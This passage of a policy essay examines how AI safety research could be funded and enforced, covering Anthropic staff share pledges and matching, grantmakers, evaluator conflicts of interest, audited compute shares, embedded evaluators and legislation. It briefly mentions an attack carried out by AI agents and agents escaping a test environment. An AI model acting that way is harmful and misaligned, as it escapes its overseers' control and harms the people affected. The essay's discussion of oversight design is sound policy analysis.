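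Gifts that bring the donor few other benefits are better evidence of concern about AI risk. One AI safety researcher reported giving $129,000 in 2025, more than his income that year, to political candidates who support AI safety and to related political work. US donors can't deduct political contributions from their taxable income, so a tax deduction doesn't explain the gift, although he may have enjoyed the approval of the online forum where he posted about it. Similarly, an Anthropic employee who gave anonymously to a group campaigning to halt the company's AI training would show more concern than one who publicly funded research that also improves Claude.

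### What a gift costs the donor

Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of shares, giving three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff and one for each one donated by newer staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch. In 2022 Anthropic's job advertisements offered the 3-to-1 match on up to half of an employee's equity grant. Staff who pledged under those terms kept them when the company later made its offer less generous.

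Under a 3-to-1 match, an employee who gives $1 million in shares delivers $4 million to charity. If the employee can deduct the whole gift and pays tax at 37 percent, the deduction saves $370,000. The gift then costs the employee $630,000, or about 16 cents for each dollar delivered:

$630,000 ÷ $4,000,000 ≈ $0.16

| Match | Charity receives | Donor's cost after tax | Cost per dollar delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
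| None | $1 million | $630,000 | 63 cents |
| 1 to 1 | $2 million | $630,000 | 32 cents |
| 3 to 1 | $4 million | $630,000 | 16 cents |

From 2026, US law limits the tax saving for people in the top bracket to 35 cents per dollar deducted. This raises the cost of a gift matched 3-to-1 only slightly, from 15.75 to 16.25 cents per dollar the charity receives.

Giving shares can be cheaper still because the donor avoids tax on their rise in value. Suppose an employee has $1 million of shares, held for more than a year and bought for almost nothing. Selling them could incur federal tax of 23.8 percent, leaving $762,000. Giving them away saves $350,000 in tax through the deduction, so the employee ends up $412,000 worse off than after a sale. With a 3-to-1 match, the employee gives up about 10 cents for each dollar the charity receives.

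Very large gifts work out less favourably. In general, US donors can deduct gifts of shares only up to 30 percent of their income each year, though they can carry the unused part forward for five more years. An employee who earns $1 million a year and gives $10 million in shares could therefore deduct at most $1.8 million over six years:

6 × 30% × $1,000,000 = $1,800,000

At a 35 percent tax rate, the deduction saves $630,000, so the $10 million gift costs the employee $9.37 million. A 3-to-1 match brings the total to $40 million, of which each dollar costs the employee about 23 cents. Selling other shares in the same year would raise the employee's income and therefore the deduction limit, which is one reason to give in the year of a large sale.

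In all of these examples, the match lowers the cost of giving more than the tax deduction does. Even so, only about half of Anthropic's employees take part, according to *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* in The New Indian Express. The others may be newer staff with a less generous match, or they may want to keep their money.

Some employees may also pledge because doing so gives them special votes. Together, the founders and employees can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to thezvi. An employee who is concerned about risk might want those votes to help get more resources for safety research.

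Anthropic pays the match in shares, so its other shareholders bear most of the cost by owning a slightly smaller part of the company. The match doesn't use cash that could have paid for chips or researchers. The company's accounts show a non-cash expense connected with the giving, according to Weinberg in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares, about 3 percent of its stock, for pledges made before 30 September 2026.

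### From pledge to grant

A pledged share has to pass through several stages before it pays for any research, and it can get stuck or change direction at each of them:

1. **Pledge.** The employee promises the shares and Anthropic reserves more for the match. The employee might leave before the shares vest, or might never carry out the pledge.
2. **Waiting.** Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The share price could fall before then.
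3. **Transfer.** The employee moves the shares into a donor-advised fund. Anthropic works with several providers of these accounts, including one called Daffy. The employee can now claim the tax deduction and can't take the shares back.
4. **Holding.** The provider sells the shares and invests the money. US law sets no deadline for granting it to a working charity, so it can stay in the account for years.
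5. **Grant.** The employee recommends a charity, which might study AI alignment or might distribute malaria nets. The provider checks that the charity is eligible and normally follows the recommendation.
6. **Spending.** The charity hires people and buys computing time, if it can find suitable researchers.

Suppose an employee pledges $1 million in shares with a 3-to-1 match, and the price falls by a quarter before the transfer. The account receives $3 million instead of $4 million. If the employee recommends grants of a fifth of the money in the first year, and a third of those grants go to safety research, the field gets $200,000:

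$3,000,000 × 1/5 × 1/3 = $200,000

That is 5 percent of the $4 million that a headline about the pledge might have reported. The remaining $2.4 million is still in the account and could later go to safety research or to something else. Adding up pledges, transfers and grants would count the same shares three times, so anyone reporting a total for charitable giving should specify which stage it measures.

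### How much the largest donors have promised

The table below lists the main commitments that might pay for safety research. The Anthropic figures depend on its share price. The founders' total uses the listing price of $83 a share, while the other Anthropic totals use about $95.

| Source | Promised | For safety research | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion | No set amount | Unknown |
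| Anthropic's employees | About $23 billion | Each donor decides | Unknown |
| Anthropic's match | About $53 billion | Depends on the donors' choices | Unknown |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion | No set amount | Unknown |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, with at least $1 billion in the first year | Part of one programme, amount unknown | Unknown |
| Coefficient Giving | No single total | One of several causes, amount unknown | More than $8 billion directed to all causes since 2014 |

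The founders' pledge shows how much these totals can change. Forbes put each founder's wealth at $3.7 billion in January 2026, which would have made the seven pledges worth about $21 billion together. Transformer estimated their value at $37.8 billion in March, and KSL estimated it at $112 billion in November, using the listing price. The founders had promised the same 80 percent of their wealth throughout, and a fall in the share price could shrink the pledge just as quickly.

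TechCrunch's figures for employees imply an average match of about 2.3 to 1, since $53 billion is about 2.3 times $23 billion. If every pledge is matched at either 3 to 1 or 1 to 1, about 65 percent of the pledged money gets the higher rate. Most of the money therefore comes from longer-serving staff, whose shares have also had the most time to rise in value.

These employees may be the most promising source of money for safety research. According to UA.News, TechCrunch's interviews with staff and institutions suggested that much of their giving would go to AI safety research and organisations linked to effective altruism. But effective altruists also support global health and animal welfare. An employee who leaves the choice to GiveWell, which recommends charities by cost-effectiveness, may pay for malaria medicine and bed nets.

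The Public Benefit Fund is a much less likely source of money for safety research. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would put 5 percent of its shares into the fund if shareholders approve. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent, next at a share price of $124.50. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps safety and interpretability research inside the business because it has both public and commercial value. It describes the fund as a way to pay for other things, such as large gifts to nonprofits or direct payments to groups of people.

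The company's main example was the effect of AI on workers, for which it had already committed $200 million. UA.News calls that money the fund's first commitment, but Fortune (2026) reported it in June, four months before Anthropic announced the fund. Other early gifts have also gone elsewhere. Anthropic gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco in November, and the US Treasury secretary said at least one co-founder would donate to a savings programme for children.

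The fund, the founders' pledge, the employees' pledges and the match add up to about 18 percent of Anthropic's shares. That is close to the company's own figure of roughly 20 percent for the "public good", reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. These shares are intended for charitable causes of every kind, not only safety research.

In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning practical ways to protect society from the risks of AI. The announcement didn't divide the money between the two. Resilience could include alignment research, but it could equally mean better computer security for hospitals. Even a tenth of the first $1 billion would be $100 million, a large sum for a field as small as safety research.

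Most of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so until the company goes public, the foundation needs to sell shares privately or find cash elsewhere to pay large grants. In October 2026, Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had decided who would choose the beneficiaries of its plans to share wealth, or how open the process would be.

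Coefficient Giving has by far the longest record of paying for safety research, and was funding it before OpenAI existed. It began as Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Its total of more than $8 billion covers global health, animal welfare and the effective altruism movement as well as AI safety. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell alone to $1 billion. Transformer's comparison in March implies a total of about $4 billion, so the two totals may cover different things.

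### How large the field is now

There doesn't seem to be a reliable current total for the money that safety research gets from outside the companies, but the number of people working in the field allows a rough estimate. In 2025 about 1,100 people worked full time at known AI safety organisations, roughly 600 of them on technical research and the rest on policy and other work. More than 200 of the 1,100 worked for AI companies or government bodies, which donors don't normally fund. If each of the other 850 or so cost $250,000 a year, including computing and overheads, the total would be a little over $200 million.

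The true figure could easily be half or twice as much, because the average cost is a guess and the count leaves out academics who study safety outside safety organisations. Even so, the new pledges are very large by comparison. The employees' pledges and the match are together worth about $76 billion, so giving 1 percent of that to safety research each year would provide $760 million. The field would struggle to spend that much well at first.

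### When to give and through whom

Kaufman's argument for giving early depends on how quickly other money arrives. Suppose a small research group expects $2 million this year and $20 million next year. A gift of $500,000 would add 25 percent to its budget this year but only 2.5 percent next year. The early gift could pay for a research manager and an office, which would help the group use the later money. Many Anthropic employees can't make large gifts before spring 2027, so other donors' money may be especially useful in the few months before then.

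But a group that expands too soon could run out of money if the pledges come late. Donors can reduce this risk by paying for two or three years of a new post at once. Waiting also lets a donor learn which groups do good work and which problems the companies are neglecting. In Gan's model, though, early safety research protects against more of the later danger, so a donor who waits five years to learn more might miss the period that matters most.

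Choosing grants takes time that employees may not have. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Donors can hand the work to specialists. Coefficient invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join funds for particular causes, including AI safety. Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project offer similar services.

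The drawback is that many donors could end up relying on the same few people's judgement. Coefficient acknowledged this in an October 2025 post asking for more AI safety funders to correct its blind spots. If Anthropic's employees respond by giving through Coefficient, the field will have more money but few additional independent opinions about how to spend it. An employee who knows a neglected research area well could instead make some grants directly and leave the rest to a specialist.

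### Whether the pledges will hold

Past pledges by rich people justify some doubt. Critics cited by Fore say that most signatories of the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth, have not yet followed through. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have given away their fortunes. David Callahan, editor of Inside Philanthropy, said that very rich people tend to give modestly at first, partly because they are busy.

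Wealth can also change what people want. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that the movement has worried for years about "value drift", people losing their earlier commitments, and that this has happened to some of its leading figures. An employee who promised half of a small equity grant in 2022 may be less willing to give it away when the shares are worth $20 million and friends are buying large houses.

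Anthropic's employees may do better than this record suggests. They made many of their pledges before they were rich, and because of the match, charities could lose four dollars for every dollar an employee keeps. Callahan and Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has criticised effective altruism harshly, expect them mostly to keep their promises. Adam Nash, Daffy's chief executive, thinks people in AI will give sooner than earlier donors did because they see the technology's effects at work every day. Nash has a commercial interest in that prediction, since Daffy provides accounts for such gifts.

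According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' 50.1 percent vote comes from a separate share with no economic rights, so they can also give away their stock without giving up control. This removes one common reason for founders to delay giving, but the pledge doesn't reduce their power over how the company divides its compute.

A donor who worries about changing their mind can move shares into a donor-advised fund as soon as the rules allow. They can't spend the money on themselves after that, but they can still recommend other charities if they lose interest in AI safety. A multi-year grant agreement with a research group gives more protection against a change of mind and lets the group hire people on longer contracts.

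The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX makes many charities especially cautious. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading donor to effective altruist causes and was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. When FTX failed in November 2022, its charitable fund couldn't pay grants it had promised, and the bankruptcy led to demands that some recipients return money they had already received.

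Kaufman thinks the same is unlikely to happen with gifts from Anthropic staff. The staff earned their shares legitimately, so charities could keep money they had already received even if the whole AI industry crashed. A crash could still wipe out unpaid pledges, so a sensible research group would base its hiring plans on money in the bank and signed agreements, and would seek several funders whose wealth doesn't all depend on AI companies.

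### Grantees that examine the companies

Many of the groups that could use this money also evaluate the companies it comes from. An evaluator that depends on gifts from Anthropic employees may hesitate to publish a finding that would lower the value of the donors' shares. The donors don't have to ask for a milder report, because the evaluator can work out what they could lose. Their equity creates the same conflict of interest here as it does inside the company.

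The February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, recommends that major AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that version, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviews. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from people who own them.

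The groups have different policies on accepting money from AI companies and their staff. METR told Transformer that it doesn't take money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It added that it usually applies tighter limits and has turned down donations to stay impartial. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had not published policies on donations from the companies' employees.

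METR's rule would presumably exclude the Public Benefit Fund, because Anthropic owns the fund outright. Donor-advised funds are harder to screen because they let people give anonymously. An evaluator might not know that a grant came from an executive at a company it is testing. It could refuse anonymous grants above a certain size, or ask the fund's provider to confirm that the donor doesn't work for any company the evaluator tests.

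The donors' views also affect which groups exist. Transformer expects groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, to get little of the Anthropic money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's US branch, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund PauseAI to serve Anthropic's interests. A funder might also refuse because it thinks the campaign won't work. But if all the large funders have similar opinions and friends, a group with an unpopular criticism could fail to find money even if none of them acts in bad faith.

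Refusing all money from people connected with AI would leave the field much smaller and exclude donors who know a great deal about the risks. Wenar said he would be very enthusiastic about employees using their wealth to improve their own industry. A reasonable compromise is for employees to fund research that doesn't judge their employer, such as academic alignment work, while evaluators rely on donors with no stake in AI companies. Moskovitz and Tuna reduced their conflict of interest by transferring their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025, so that they wouldn't personally profit from it.

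Journalism has the same problem. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in its article about where the Anthropic money might go. Transformer's publisher refuses personal donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Readers can allow for an interest they know about, so a nonprofit that tests models could list its donors and their employers in each report.

### Whether outside money replaces company spending

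A gift adds less than its full amount to safety research if a company responds by cutting its own safety spending. Suppose a donor gives $20 million to an outside laboratory that looks for hidden goals in AI models, and a company then cancels a similar $5 million project. Total spending on safety research rises by only $15 million, and the company could spend the $5 million it saved on a larger training run.

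There seems to be no direct evidence of how often this happens. Anthropic's explanation of what it keeps in-house suggests that the risk depends on the kind of research. The company pays for safety work that also has commercial value, so an outside gift for that work is more likely to replace its own spending. This is less likely with research that brings in no customers or might show the company's products to be unsafe, because the company has less reason to pay for it.

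Donors would struggle to replace much of what the largest companies spend on safety research. About $6.5 billion of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving customers. If safety research used 6 percent of this, the same share as it had of research compute in the company's sample week, its compute alone would have cost about $390 million in those six months. That is probably more than donors give in a full year to all safety research outside the companies.

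Outside work can also lead a company to spend more on safety. When an independent tester finds a serious flaw in a model, executives may have to move staff and chips to fix it, and that effort is large compared with the tester's budget. Executives are more likely to respond this way if the tester can publish its findings, since customers and regulators can then ask what the company has done about them.

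Donors who fund independent reviews may have to accept that their money replaces some of what the company would have spent. Reviews help a company persuade customers and governments that its models are safe, so it would be fair for the company to pay for them. But a reviewer that takes the company's money loses some of its independence. Donors who cover the cost are partly subsidising the company in exchange for a review that outsiders have more reason to trust. A levy on all the large AI companies, with a public body choosing the reviewers, could avoid both problems, but donors can't create one on their own.

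## Making a commitment hold

Donors can pay for outside research, but they can't stop a company from taking back chips it has promised to its own safety teams. A company can make its promises easier to check by wording them precisely, publishing audited figures or letting outsiders work inside it. Governments can set minimum shares, restrict the use of new models, make companies pay for harm, or subsidise safety research. Hardly anyone has tried these ideas on AI companies, so there is little evidence of how well they work. Each also leaves some way to comply without doing more safety research.

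### What a commitment has to specify

As OpenAI's 2023 pledge showed, outsiders can't check a promise of compute without a clear total, a schedule and a definition of the work that counts. A commitment also has to say what follows a breach. A company might promise the following:

> In every quarter of 2027 and 2028, the company will use at least 10 percent of its compute for safety research, measured in H100-equivalent hours. Product safeguards don't count, and neither does work that improves capability as much as safety. An outside auditor will publish the share within 30 days. If the company falls short, it will make up the missing hours in the next quarter and won't start a new frontier training run until it has.

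Suppose the company uses 100 million hours in the first quarter and gives safety research 7 million. It then owes 3 million hours. If it uses 120 million hours in the second quarter, safety research should get 15 million, or 12.5 percent:

10% × 120 million + 3 million = 15 million

The quarterly schedule stops executives from postponing everything to the last year. The ban on new training runs matters more, because it deprives the company of something it wants and takes effect without anyone having to decide on a punishment.

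Quarterly targets can also cause waste. A company that is behind near the end of a quarter could run huge, uninformative safety experiments just to meet its target. Letting safety teams save unused hours for later would reduce that temptation, as long as executives can't use the saved hours as an excuse to refuse requests. A matching commitment on staff would also help.

A precise promise can turn out to be wrong. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defended vague and explicitly provisional company commitments as first versions that companies could test and improve. He argued that waiting for mature research could take decades. That is a good reason to let a company change its 10 percent figure, but not as soon as the figure becomes inconvenient. The company could require a board vote and six months' public notice for any cut, and still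 have to make up the hours it had already missed.

### Reporting compute and auditing the report

Dean and Larsen's proposed procedure for measuring compute could also produce the figure an auditor would publish. A company would log its jobs, classify them, publish the split and have a third party verify it. Some details matter especially for enforcement. The log would show which AI agent started a research job and which jobs followed from it, so an auditor could trace a chain of automated work. The company would also mark any customer use that later feeds into training, because that use helps build the next model. Reports might come out every two weeks, each with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

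Anthropic's figures for July show that a company can classify its compute and publish a rough split, but no company seems to have gone through the whole procedure.

The main weakness is that a company can label capability work as safety research. It has little reason to do this while the report is only for information, but it would have more if capability research were limited. In Dean and Larsen's example, a slowdown cuts capability research from 66 to 20 percent of compute, so a company would benefit from each capability project it could pass off as safety research. They think their basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have that incentive.

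Mislabelling can happen without a conspiracy, because a team that wants chips can describe its project in safety terms and a busy manager can approve it. The company could also pay another firm to do capability work on chips that never appear in the log. Dean and Larsen want each report to state that the company isn't doing either of these things, so that executives have a strong reason to check.

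The main check on labels is the random sample of about 30 non-capability projects that each report describes. The draw favours larger projects in proportion to their compute, so the mislabelled share also has to be a share of compute rather than of projects. If a tenth of the claimed compute belongs to mislabelled work, each draw has a 90 percent chance of missing it. The chance that 30 draws include at least one mislabelled project is about 96 percent:

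1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

The auditor still has to recognise the project as capability work. The last column assumes that the auditor recognises half of the mislabelled projects in the sample:

| Share of claimed compute that is mislabelled | Sample includes at least one case | Auditor recognises at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 26% |
| 5% | 79% | 53% |
| 10% | 96% | 79% |
| 20% | 99.9% | 96% |

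Even with a perfect auditor, finding no mislabelling in thirty projects only makes it unlikely that more than about a tenth of the compute is mislabelled. If 2 percent is mislabelled, a perfect auditor's chance of detecting it rises from 45 percent after one report to 97 percent after six, or about three months.

Repetition doesn't help if the auditor can't recognise a certain kind of project. A short description of work on "more reliable reasoning" could fit either category. The auditor would need to see the code and results, and could check a year later whether the company had used the method to train its next model.

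Dean and Larsen estimate that extra auditing measures could limit the error in a company's report of its compute use to about 6 percent, even if the company tries hard to cheat. If that means 6 percentage points of all compute, the report could easily confirm a fall in capability research from 66 to 20 percent, but not a rise in safety research from 4 to 8 percent. Audited reports may therefore work better for limiting capability research than for protecting a small safety budget.

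A company must also face a financial penalty for a false report. Dean and Larsen would start by putting the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. That law prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it caps penalties at $1 million per violation. By comparison, one percent of Anthropic's compute cost about $7 million every two weeks in the first half of 2026. Dean and Larsen want the figures moved as soon as possible into financial disclosures, where a false statement could lead to much larger claims from investors.

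### Minimum shares of compute

A government could set the share itself. Under a proposal in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, companies would eventually have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The safety minimum would start at around 5 percent, so that little would go wrong if companies wasted that compute or used it for capability research, and would rise once the rules seemed to work. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

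The proposal avoids much of the labelling problem by making companies publish the research. Suppose a capability project uses $10 million of compute and would give a company a $30 million advantage if kept secret. If rivals can read the results and copy the code, the company loses most of that advantage but still pays the $10 million, so it would do better to use its safety compute for actual safety research. The auditor mainly has to check that the company published the work, which is easier than judging its purpose.

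But a company that has to publish its safety research may keep its best code and newest methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the results less relevant to its real models. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some exceptions, such as for code that shows how a model is designed, and let researchers ask auditors for others. Any capability gains from the published research would still spread to every competitor. The group assumes in its forecasts that the 25 percent for safety advances capability as much as another 5 percent of capability research would, so the rule would in effect allow twice as much capability research as it appears to.

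Companies could also cheat on the customer minimum. An outside firm could buy access to a model, use it to produce training data and sell that data back to the company. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. It thinks whistleblowers might be enough to enforce these bans if penalties were harsh, but would prefer auditors with extensive access.

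No government has tried a minimum share, so the case for one rests on reasoning and forecasts. Anthropic probably gives safety research a little over 4 percent of its compute, and raising that to 25 percent would be a sixfold increase. If it had too few researchers, the company might fill its quota with large experiments that are easy to design but not very informative. The AI Futures Project recommends a pilot at 5 to 20 percent, and the lower end looks much more realistic for a first year.

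### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company have a team of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether the company follows the practices it says it does, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them.

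Embedded evaluators could also learn things about the safety share that published percentages don't show. They could find out how many times a safety team had asked for chips and how often executives had refused. They could ask the engineers whom Anthropic moved to safety work in November what they were doing in March.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests that employee-like access can be valuable. But thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies haven't delivered the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who can't see a model's design, as METR can't at Anthropic, will struggle to tell whether a project described as safety research has improved the model.

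Access doesn't give evaluators control over the budget. If they find that a safety team has lost half its chips, they can only report it, so it matters whether they may publish the finding without the company's approval. It also matters who can dismiss them, because evaluators know that a company that invited them in can usually ask them to leave.

Government pressure could make outside checks harder to refuse. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes a voluntary September accord between the White House and AI companies, under which internal and external auditors assess safety. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An external auditor may still see much less than an embedded evaluator would.

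### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Another approach is to restrict how companies use their newest models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capability research. Mathur reported that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models significantly more capable than earlier ones. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only once at least nine months have passed since it finished training.

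If a company finishes a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait applies for about an eighth of the time and a 90-day wait for three quarters of it. Under the nine-month rule, the models used to help with research would usually be two generations behind the newest one.

A waiting period doesn't require spending on safety research, but if it exempts safety work, safety teams have the best model to themselves for a while. That could help them a lot when agents do much of the research. The AI Futures Project says the nine-month rule would slow progress most at high levels of capability, whereas minimum shares slow it more at lower levels. This timing is an advantage in Gan's model, where most of the danger comes late.

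Teams might relabel their work to use the exemption, so the AI Futures Project would drop the exemption if it proved too easy to game. A company might also split one large advance into several small upgrades, none of them "significantly" more capable, or use a model before its training has officially ended. Dean and Larsen's logs would help with this because they record which model did each job and what the job led to. Anthropic's trial has just begun and has no published results.

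### What laws and bills require

None of the main US laws and bills sets a minimum for safety research. The European Union comes closer with its 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to give the people who manage severe risks appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute. The code doesn't define how much is appropriate, so a company could defend almost any amount. But a regulator can ask the company to explain its choice. No outsider could do that when OpenAI's Superalignment team ran short of chips.

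American states have concentrated on disclosure. Tam explains in *United States*, a guide for AI developers, that California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These audits will check whether companies follow their own safety policies, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

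If a company wrote a 10 percent safety share into its policy, it would therefore have to answer to an auditor about that share every year in Illinois. The same rule gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the number out of the policy. California may go further. Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations in November that would let the state set baseline standards, require independent testing, and cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

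Several federal proposals were under discussion in late 2026:

| Proposal | Main power or duty | Likely effect on safety research |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards, limits on growth in capability | Could free compute, but wouldn't assign it to safety |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Rewards work that helps a model win approval |
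| FRONTIER Act | Audits by licensed outside organisations | Rewards work that auditors look for |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must be able to shut systems down | Pays for control systems more than research |
| National AI Charter Act | Companies need a federal charter to operate | Gives a safety officer direct access to the board |

The SAFE AI Act could affect the division of compute most directly. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let a federal agency make companies set and obey limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one such input, so the agency could presumably cap the compute used for capability research. The company could then give all the freed chips to customers rather than to safety research. Most of the bill's measures would also take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer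 Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, adds that companies would face civil penalties and that states could set stronger rules.

The charter proposal would require executives to sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). If a certification included the safety share, an executive who knowingly inflated it could face criminal charges. But the proposal is only a framework so far and doesn't define an AI company.

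Fines have to be large to change how AI companies spend money. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on compute in the first half of 2026, so a $2 million fine is roughly 4 percent of that. If a law used the same daily fine to enforce a minimum share of compute for safety research, a company with Anthropic's compute spending that fell short by 10 percent of its compute would save money by paying the fine. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests penalties that depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, which would be harder to treat as a business expense.

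Definitions can also leave gaps. The Kill Switch Act covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that happen outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack, which prompted the bill, involved an unreleased model and began during a test, so the bill might not have covered it.

Rules about testing and reporting discourage companies from neglecting safety only if someone examines the results critically. thezvi doubts that a law could define risk reports tightly enough to stop a determined company from gaming them, and notes that Anthropic wrote one framework for California's law and kept a separate one as its real policy. The regulator also needs staff who understand the reports. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, an amount Anthropic spends on compute in less than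 two days.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to fund research that prevents harm. The incentive becomes much weaker when the possible harm exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. A $600 million safety programme would halve that chance. The programme would save the public an expected $5 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than $50 billion, so it would save only $250 million:

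0.5% × $50 billion = $250 million

The company would reject the programme. But if the law made it buy $200 billion of insurance, a fair premium would be $2 billion a year. Halving the risk would lower the premium to $1 billion, and the programme would pay for itself.

This works only if the insurer can tell that the risk has halved. Insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company that knows someone else will pay has less reason to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares cases from other industries and finds that insurers have sometimes reduced harm and sometimes increased it. Some audited their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. Others underpriced their policies to win business, or encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information.

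Trout recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks from AI, which ordinary policies usually exclude. A single specialised insurer would cover a few large developers, which would ideally own it jointly. It could fund safety research that benefits all of them but that none wants to pay for alone. Trout would bar a company from insuring itself through a subsidiary, because then nobody outside the company would check the risk. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though that company didn't fund Trout's research.

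Liability could make companies spend more on preventing another attack by their agents, since victims can sue and insurers can estimate the damage. It does little to prevent human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect damages. An insurer that renews its policies every year also has little reason to reward research that won't be useful for five years. In the essay that thezvi discusses, Amodei supports existing liability rules but says they aren't enough to ensure safety without regulation.

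### Subsidised compute

A government could also make safety research cheaper by paying for its compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists steering compute towards beneficial uses as one way governments could influence AI. Compute suits this purpose because it is easy to measure and because a government can withhold it from people who break the conditions, which it can't do with data or algorithms.

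A subsidy may not increase the recipient company's safety research. Suppose a company uses 5,000 of its own chips for safety research and the government lends it 3,000 more. The company can move 3,000 of its own chips to capability research, leaving safety with the same 5,000. Paying only for chips above the original 5,000 would prevent this, but a company that expected this rule might cut its safety research beforehand to lower the starting point. Lending the chips to universities or nonprofits avoids the problem, though their researchers would still need access to advanced models.

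Making compute cheaper for every purpose is riskier. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. In the model, when the developers are alike, a general compute subsidy increases the danger if extra spending raises performance faster than safety, and reduces it if safety rises faster.

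In the model, subsidising a developer that was much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually reduced the danger, but subsidising one that was only somewhat more concerned often increased it. These results come from calculations rather than from the behaviour of real companies, but they are a good reason to tie a subsidy to safety research instead of giving cheap chips to whichever company has the best reputation.

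### Agreements between companies

Companies could avoid some competitive pressure by all promising the same share of their resources to safety, but US antitrust law makes this difficult. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to limit capability research to 40 percent of their compute, customers would wait longer for better models, and a court might find the agreement illegal. A company that adopts the same limit on its own avoids this legal risk.

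Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Amodei has acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, according to The Indian Express.

The Cybersecurity Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust claims when they share information about vulnerabilities and incidents, and a draft bill from June 2026 would renew it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). This protection could cover a warning about how AI agents escaped from a test environment, but probably not an agreement about research budgets.

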